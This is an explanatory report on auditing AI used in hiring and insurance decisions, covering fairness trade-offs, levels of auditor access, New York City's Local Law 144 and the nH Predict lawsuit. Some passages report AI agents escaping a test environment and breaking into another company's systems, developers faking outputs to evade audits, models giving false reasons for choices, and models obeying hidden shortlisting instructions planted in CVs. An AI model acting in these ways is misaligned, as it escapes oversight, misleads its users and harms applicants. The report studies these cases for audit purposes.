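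Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag requests for care that don't meet its coverage rules. Two groups of patients each submit 1,000 requests. The share that fails the rules, called the base rate, is half in group A and a fifth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail the rules | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
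| False negative rate (failing requests the model misses) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (valid requests the model flags) | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of failing requests. But a patient in group A with a valid request is four times as likely to have it flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that forces this result. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. Then:

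FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate depends only on the base rate p, so groups with different base rates have different false positive rates. The insurer could equalise the two rates at 20% by wrongly flagging 160 valid requests in group B instead of 40, but then only half of group B's flags would be correct.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the rating had been equally accurate for both groups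 and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference in reoffending rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. Their first condition is calibration. For example, among the people in each group who get a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be positive cases, which here are requests that fail the rules. The other two conditions are that positive cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should negative cases.

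A little algebra shows why these clash. Calibrated scores must average out to each group's base rate, 50% and 20% in the insurance example. Let x be the average score that positive cases get in both groups, and y the average that negative cases get. Then:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means a model that is never wrong. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

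A calibrated model can still equalise one type of error across groups. But Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that no method of doing so works better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions, which is hard to defend to the people affected. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which studied pretrial release decisions, found a large trade-off between satisfying fairness criteria and protecting public safety in the Florida data.

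The auditor therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice should depend on what happens to a flagged person. If a flag only prompts a nurse to take a second look, it is reasonable to want flags to be equally reliable for everyone. If a flag leads to a denial, the false positive rate matters more. In hiring, the false negative rate matters more. The auditor should report the other measures too, but should name the chosen one before seeing the results, because an organisation that picks its measure afterwards can often find one that it passes.

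All of this assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. If the insurer wrongly denied many of group A's earlier requests and recorded those denials as correct, some of the 500 "failing" requests were valid, and the audit will understate the harm to group A.

### Validity and the training records

Employers have a worse version of this problem. A traditional validity study compares scores with later job performance, which exists only for people who were hired. If the software rejected every low scorer, the study has no performance data for them. Yet these studies are how an employer shows, under the Uniform Guidelines, that a procedure with an adverse impact is related to the job.

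Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, work around the missing outcomes by building cases with a known right answer. From 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write CVs that met exactly the stated requirements. They made weaker copies by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger copies by adding one to three preferred ones. A valid system should pick the better-qualified CV in a pair, and decline to choose when the two differ only in signs of race or sex.

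An auditor needs to test a system both on pairs of equally qualified candidates and on pairs where one candidate is better qualified. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, picked the better candidate in only about half of the pairs that differed by a single qualification, but nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. This tendency to refuse helped its results on the equal pairs. A system that always refused would have a perfect record on equal pairs but could never produce the shortlist a recruiter needs.

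Passing the test is a minimum requirement. One real applicant seldom has all of another's qualifications and more, and when Castleman and colleagues used real CVs from an online forum, correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Their method also relies on the job description, so if the employer asks for a degree that the work doesn't need, a model that rewards the degree will look valid.

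To catch that kind of fault, the auditor has to examine the label and the training records. It is useful to ask who recorded the label and why, whose cases are missing, and whether an independent measure is consistent with the label. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered in this way that a health algorithm was predicting the cost of patients' care, when hospitals wanted to know how ill the patients were. Examining records can show where a fault might come from, but the auditor still has to run the model to see whether the fault affected its decisions.

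### What the auditor gets to see

The more access an auditor has, the more of these methods they can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor submits cases and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its learned parameters and its internal activity on each case. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results, as well as help from the developer's staff.

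Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to see more than a system's outputs. No finite number of test cases can rule out a failure on some other case. Outputs alone also don't show which part of the system produced a result, so a low score might come from the model or from software that misread the CV. And a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the system.

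Their example of what access to a model's internals adds is a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If an auditor can't detect a user's politics anywhere in the model's internal activity, that is better evidence against pandering than many sample conversations. An auditor could use the same check to look for an applicant's sex inside a hiring model, although finding it there wouldn't prove that the model uses it.

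Much of their case rests on hidden capabilities and deliberate attacks on large general models, which matter less for an insurer's length-of-stay predictor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the more moderate position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that whether an auditor needs more depends on the context. It also points out that output tests work on any type of model and reflect how the system would behave in practice. The second advantage is lost if the developer fakes the outputs.

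Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the dispute experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups, then trained auditing programs to estimate each gap. With all but the smallest auditing programs, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between the two groups' average outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mostly needs more of them.

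In a second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different but similar case. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. With access to the model's raw scores and internal layers, the auditor ranked a fake answer as more suspicious than an honest one roughly 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. These models had only five inputs, so the figures won't apply to a commercial recruiting system, but the reasons for the results probably will.

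In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than "direct access to source code", such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The two experiments provide some evidence for it when the aim is to measure a gap between groups, but not when the aim is to check whether a company's answers are genuine.

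More internal access isn't always better, either. Goyal and colleagues also trained programs to detect lies told by large language models. On a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect, programs with full access to internals and all the available data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains hidden |
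|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Selection rates, effects of a changed name, and error rates if true outcomes are available | Whether the outputs are genuine, and which part of the system caused them |
| The model's internals | Signs of faked outputs, and whether a protected trait is detectable inside the model | Whether the label was a sensible choice, and how staff use the score |
| Data, documentation and staff | What the label means, who is missing from the records, and which thresholds and versions were in use | How the model actually behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

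For models trained on an organisation's own records, the last row is probably more useful than the second, because an auditor can't detect a badly chosen label, like the health-cost algorithm's, from the model's internal numbers.

Usually no single party has everything listed in the table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a company that deploys another firm's model as the typical case of grey-box access, and an outside regulator as the typical case of black-box access. An employer that rents its screening software has the applicants and the outcomes, while the supplier has the model and its training data, so a thorough audit needs both companies to cooperate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders sometimes notice behaviour in real use that never appears in a developer's own tests.

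### How long a finding lasts

An audit finding holds only for the model version, prompt, threshold and applicant pool that the auditor used. There is little evidence on how prompts affect bias. Gao and colleagues write that bias depends on how the employer prompts the model, but they used the same prompt throughout, and Castleman and colleagues got similar results with three wordings. An auditor should still test the employer's actual prompt and settings. Gao and colleagues set their models to give the same answer every time, which a deployed system may not do.

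Changing the threshold can change the audit's result even if the model stays the same. If the employer in the first example lowers its threshold, the software might advance 320 of the 400 men and 68 of the 100 women. The ratio is then 0.85, and the employer passes.

A change in who applies can also change the ratio. Suppose the employer keeps its original threshold and runs a campaign that attracts another 100 women, most of them new to the field. The software advances 15 of them. Women's selection rate falls from 35% to 25%, and its ratio to men's rate falls from 0.70 to 0.50, though the model scores every CV as it did before. An auditor who saw only the ratio might blame the model for a drop caused by the employer's outreach.

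Monitoring between audits is meant to catch such changes. The organisation tracks selection rates by group, the spread of scores, how often staff override the system and how many appeals succeed. This can quickly show a change but usually not its cause, and some errors take months to appear. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. An employer that tests a perfectly fair system every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap within a year.

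Repeating the whole audit after every small update would be wasteful. It is sensible to rerun a standard set of paired tests on each new version, and to order a full audit after retraining with new data or a new label, a change of supplier or threshold, use for a different kind of job or claim, or when a monitored figure leaves a range agreed in advance. Some of the test cases should be new each time, because a model may have been trained on any test that has been public for a while. Castleman and colleagues generate theirs from current job adverts partly for this reason.

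### Independence, secrecy and missing data

Most auditors are employed or paid by the organisation they audit, and those who want to be hired again have a reason to choose the more lenient measure. Yashwant and colleagues' automated audit, designed largely by staff of a recruitment company, offers such a choice. It compares each result with a strict "research" threshold and a looser one intended for executives and lawyers. The looser threshold is openly labelled, but a less careful company could show its board only that comparison.

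Financial auditing offers a partial answer. Casper and colleagues point to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets rules on conflicts of interest that public agencies enforce. They also want auditors to state in every audit what access they had, which would take almost no effort.

Independent auditors tend to get less access, since a company is more willing to open its systems to people it has chosen and can supervise. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An employer or insurer could impose similar terms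 on its own auditor unless the law prevents it.

Companies justify such limits by citing trade secrets and privacy, and outsiders have in fact used ordinary query access to copy models and extract training data. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking it away. The company can let them write tests on a mock model and then run them on the real one, or it can give them a secure room on its premises. International nuclear inspectors already do sensitive work on site. Contracts can add the confidentiality duties that financial auditors accept. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could bargain by offering more queries and data instead. In their own results, extra queries made up for missing internals when the auditor was measuring a gap between groups, but did not help expose faked yes-or-no answers.

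Missing demographic data is a harder problem because auditors need the data to calculate an impact ratio. An employer can ask applicants to volunteer the information and keep the answers from recruiters, but applicants who answer may differ from those who don't. Paired tests avoid this problem by using invented applicants, but they provide no information about the real applicant pool.

An auditor can also guess each person's group from their name, but wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller. In the earlier example of 400 men and 100 women, suppose the auditor mistakes 10% of the men for women and 20% of the women for men. If the mistakes are unrelated to who advances, the auditor will count 187 successes among 380 "men" and 48 among 120 "women". The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so an employer that was below the four-fifths guideline appears to meet it.

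US regulators are about to have less of this data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Those reports counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could have used them to calculate a screening tool's impact ratio. But the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, and investigators often use such signs to decide which employer to examine first.

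## What have audits of hiring systems found?

Outsiders can rarely test the hiring products that employers buy, so most published audits test general language models, which anyone can query. The main public evidence on the products themselves comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish audit results since July 2023.

### Names and interview decisions

Gao and colleagues modelled their paired test on a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Within the same employer, the contact rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave each language model the company, job title, location and date of a real entry-level vacancy, along with one invented applicant's profile, and the model returned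 "yes" or "no".

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour White names. The thirteen later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. The researchers also compared men's and women's names, using 48,048 pairs and thirteen of the models, and found a similar pattern. In the table, "weak" marks a gap that is no longer significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

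| Model | Race gap (points) | Race pairs answered differently | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White names, 2.12 | 5.8% | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 9.5% | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black names, 0.61 | 3.8% | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black names, 3.01 | 15.2% | Women, 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black names, 0.70 | 4.1% | Women, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No clear gap | 3.7% | Women, 0.53 |
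| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.37 (weak) | 8.1% | No clear gap |
| GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | 11.7% | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 | 9.2% | Women, 2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black names, 0.40 (weak) | 6.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Black names, 1.04 | 5.6% | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | 7.4% | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black names, 0.67 | 2.3% | Women, 0.18 (weak) |
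| GLM-5.1 | Black names, 1.60 | 5.9% | Women, 0.67 |

How much a gap of two or three points matters depends on how often the model advances applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, rejecting about 8% of those with White names and 10% of those with Black names. A Black name therefore raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. The impact ratio would barely reflect this, because both selection rates are close to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest race gap, but its ratio of about 0.93 would also pass the four-fifths guideline. The only gap in the table that falls below the guideline is the gender gap of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79.

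A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b shows no clear race gap because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, yet it gave the two applicants in a pair different answers 11.7% of the time, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. An applicant who lost an interview this way lost it because of her name, but not necessarily because of the race associated with it. Gao and colleagues didn't compare two names from the same racial group, so it is unclear how many of these changes came from race and how many would have followed any small change of wording in a borderline case.

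The researchers suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutral and has since brought them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-5.4-mini shows no clear gap on race or gender. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. The contrast between generations also depends on a single old model, and the researchers did not examine how any of the models were trained.

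The test was simpler than real screening, and none of the fourteen models was a hiring product. The models had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family. The profiles were fictitious. The vacancies listed no requirements, so the models had to judge fit largely from the job title, whereas an employer would normally supply the full description.

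### Recognising the better candidate

A model that treats names equally may still be bad at judging applicants. Castleman and colleagues tested nine models, and the table shows how often six of them picked the better-qualified applicant in a pair. The table gives ranges because two different language models wrote the CVs.

| Model | Correct when one qualification apart | Correct when three apart |
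|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |

The larger models did well when one applicant was much stronger than the other. But many applicants for a competitive job differ only slightly, and even the best model failed on about one in ten such pairs. For most models, nearly all the failures were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could resolve by reading both CVs. Llama 3.1 8B, however, chose the weaker applicant in about two-thirds of its failures.

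When the two applicants were equally qualified, some models picked one anyway and gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the two CVs were formatted much alike. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to pick White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that newer models tend to favour women and Black applicants if they favour anyone. Some of the CVs signalled race and sex through an award from a professional association for the applicant's group. Many human readers would find an award from an association for White men odd, so part of the difference may be a reaction to the award.

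The form of the question also affects how well a model judges. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India. They asked for six kinds of output, including a yes or no, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice between two applicants, and ran each request 20 times. When they removed three required qualifications from a CV, its average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. The yes-or-no answers changed far less. Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist the weakened CV in only two of the 14 jobs. MiniMax-M3 cut a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the CV every time.

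When comparing two applicants directly, all four models picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues shuffled the order of their pairs, so a preference for one position could lower a model's accuracy in their test without favouring any group. If an employer's software always presented applicants in the order they applied, this preference would consistently favour some of them.

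Roy and colleagues also asked 15 experts to check the CVs, and about 80% of the experts' judgements matched the intended ranking. Some of what the study counts as a model's mistake may therefore be a defensible opinion. The score threshold that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions varied from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changes models but keeps its old threshold may select a very different number of people.

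The researchers separately tested CVs containing hidden instructions that told the model to shortlist the applicant. Three of the four models often followed these instructions when the prompt had no protection against them. A model can therefore be fair across groups and still favour applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

### Opposite results from the same model

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that newer models favour women. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for the male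 versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it about interviews, but in the recruiter role it estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions.

Most of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed. The CV versions in the salary study differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues separated these causes in a further experiment on 300 CVs by pairing male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect on salary, while the male wording raised it by 1.0% to 1.5%. This effect could still be harmful, since people do tend to describe women and men in these different terms, and a test that changes only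 the name would not detect it.

The explanation doesn't work for every model. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised DeepSeek's salary estimate by 1.47% in the recruiter role. Yet Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek. A model could also plausibly learn from its training text that men earn more, and repeat this in salary estimates, while later training made it less likely to reject women. An employer that uses one model for both tasks would need to audit it on both.

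The role assigned in the prompt also mattered. When DeepSeek was assigned the role of a senior expert with fairness training, the effect of name, title and pronouns was no longer significant, but for Llama the effect remained, at about 2%.

The studies' findings on race are more consistent. In a side test with American names, Roy and colleagues detected no significant differences between groups in three of the four models they tested. One of these was GPT-oss-120b, which also showed no clear race gap in Gao and colleagues' test. The fourth model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, produced 29 significant differences. It gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's names. Roy and colleagues' main name test compared surnames common among castes and tribes that India officially classes as disadvantaged with other surnames, and found no significant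 overall difference in any model.

More realistic prompts may produce larger gaps than any of these. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. That is four times the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found with their bare prompt, so even if a short test finds no gap, an employer can't safely assume that its model is neutral.

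### Local Law 144 and the products employers buy

It is mostly unknown how far these findings apply to commercial products. Suppliers add their own prompts and CV-reading software, employers add cut-offs, and recruiters may follow or ignore the results. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller employers use general models without adapting them, but note that no reliable statistics exist. If they are right, the model audits apply fairly directly to those employers.

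Local Law 144 was meant to provide information about the tools in use. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool, including which characteristics it assesses. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it need not cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

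The auditor compares each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scores above the sample median if the tool only scores them. The median comparison can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the recruiter then reads only the top 20 applications, and these come from 15 men and five women, women's applications are read at 0.33 times the rate of men's.

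For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered every published audit they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

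A single report can contain dozens of ratios, some for very small groups, and a few will fall below 0.8 by chance alone, so the 53% does not mean that half the products discriminate. The low ratios also had no consistent direction. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had less than four-fifths of the White rate, and in the rest the pattern varied.

Missing data makes the ratios still harder to interpret, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected, and x applicants did not give their group, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

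s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 50 were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. On this worst-case assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

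Some published audits contained almost no information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools supplied by HireVue, and these audits seemed to share the same underlying results. Auditors may use test data where real data are scarce, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor had filled in the applicants' scores with a random-number function, a method that will tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does.

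### Which employers published, and what the city checked

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. A covered tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. The employer must rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software on similar applicants, the law may require only the one that gives the score more weight to publish an audit.

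Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer whose recruiter reads only the top 25 names on a ranked list could argue that it does not, because the recruiter weighs many factors when choosing among those 25. An outsider would have to see how the recruiter works to dispute this.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined the law from a job-seeker's perspective a few months after it took effect. In autumn 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

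The researchers could not call the other employers non-compliant, because an employer without an audit might be breaking the law, might have no such tool, or might have decided that its tool was outside the law's definition. They named this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

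Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. This is consistent with Gerchick and colleagues' figure of 53%, because that figure counts audits with at least one low ratio and covers another year of reports. Selective publication may also have made the results look better. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, possibly most, had ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Withholding an audit could save an employer money, because the law's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

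The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

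That last detail comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check published audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

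Enforcement may have become tougher since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. But the department enforces many consumer and labour laws, and it may not be enforcing this one more strictly. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers.

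### Was the law badly drawn or badly enforced?

Local Law 144 has done poorly at its purpose, which was to let applicants make informed choices and push employers towards fairer tools. Consumer Reports, which helped run the student study, concludes in *New Research* that job-seekers can't be expected to find the notices or make use of them. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable count of the tools in use or record of how they performed before the law.

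The department is right that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because the department looked only at companies that researchers had already identified as having published audits. Most violations would presumably be among employers that published nothing.

Better enforcement would help with some of this. The gap between one problem and 17 shows that a more careful reader could have caught many faults in the published audits. But the department still relies mainly on complaints, and an applicant is unlikely to complain about a tool when the employer has decided it doesn't have to tell her about it. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

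The law's drafting is probably the larger problem, because even employers that fully complied would publish pooled data and ratios based on the median, and nothing about age or disability. Still, the law has produced the only sizeable public collection of statistics on hiring products in use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit, but it wouldn't reveal employers that had decided the law didn't apply to them. To do that, the city would have to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would then have to audit many minor tools as well.

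## What happens when a model helps to decide insurance claims?

Outsiders can't test insurers' models with invented cases, as they do with hiring models, so most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits and government investigations. The best-documented system is nH Predict, which produced the 16.6-day projection for a nursing-home patient in 2019. Patients' families filed the main case about it, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. No court has yet decided how UnitedHealth used the tool, so most accounts of its role come from one side or the other.

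### How nH Predict works

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what nH Predict produces for a patient in a skilled nursing facility. The tool estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient may regain, how intensive the therapy should be, how likely a return to hospital is, and what help the patient will need after discharge. It also reports where similar patients went next.

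The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. If so, nH Predict is a learned system, and its training label is probably the length of earlier patients' stays. A stay can end because the patient recovers or because the insurer stops paying, so the model could repeat past wrongful denials.

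naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs the tool, has about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who follow patients during their stays. A coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth says that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the care, but that their clinical judgement ultimately determines the schedule.

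Using a model's prediction to schedule reviews could increase wrongful denials if it makes reviews more frequent, even if every physician ignores the prediction when deciding coverage. Suppose a patient needs four weeks of care, and each review carries an independent 5% risk of a wrongful denial. With four reviews instead of one, the risk of at least one wrongful denial rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Nobody has published the real risk per review, so the size of this effect is unknown.

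### What the patients allege and the company denies

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and later began physical therapy in a nursing facility. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, November 2023) reports that UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage around 20 July 2022, saying he could safely leave. He lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year until he died. Dale Tetzloff, aged 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care, but the insurer stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped paying again after 40 days.

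The central allegation is that UnitedHealth let the model's prediction replace a physician's judgement. The plaintiffs say managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the target to internal naviHealth documents reported by the news site STAT. One percent of a projected 16.6-day stay is about four hours, so such a target presumably applied to an average across many patients, but it would still give staff a strong reason to follow the predictions.

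The plaintiffs also allege that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary, and that the company quickly issued new denials to patients who had won appeals.

UnitedHealth Group's latest formal response, its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), is dated 4 September. The company denies the allegations about targets, discipline and repeated denials. It also denies the paragraph of the complaint that describes how the model works. That paragraph includes the allegation that the tool fixes when payment stops, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the six million records as well. Neither the complaint nor the answer is evidence, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their account.

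### What the court has decided

The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair competition, because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare wrote in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's own standards.

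The case is now about who made the decisions, and the court won't determine whether each patient needed more care. The outcome could therefore depend on whether UnitedHealth's clinicians really made the decisions, regardless of how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

Patients normally have to complete Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth made the process impossible to complete by issuing a new denial after each successful appeal and paying the few claims that came near the final stage. A judge has to assume at this point that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did this.

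The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, determines what evidence the plaintiffs can get. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on:

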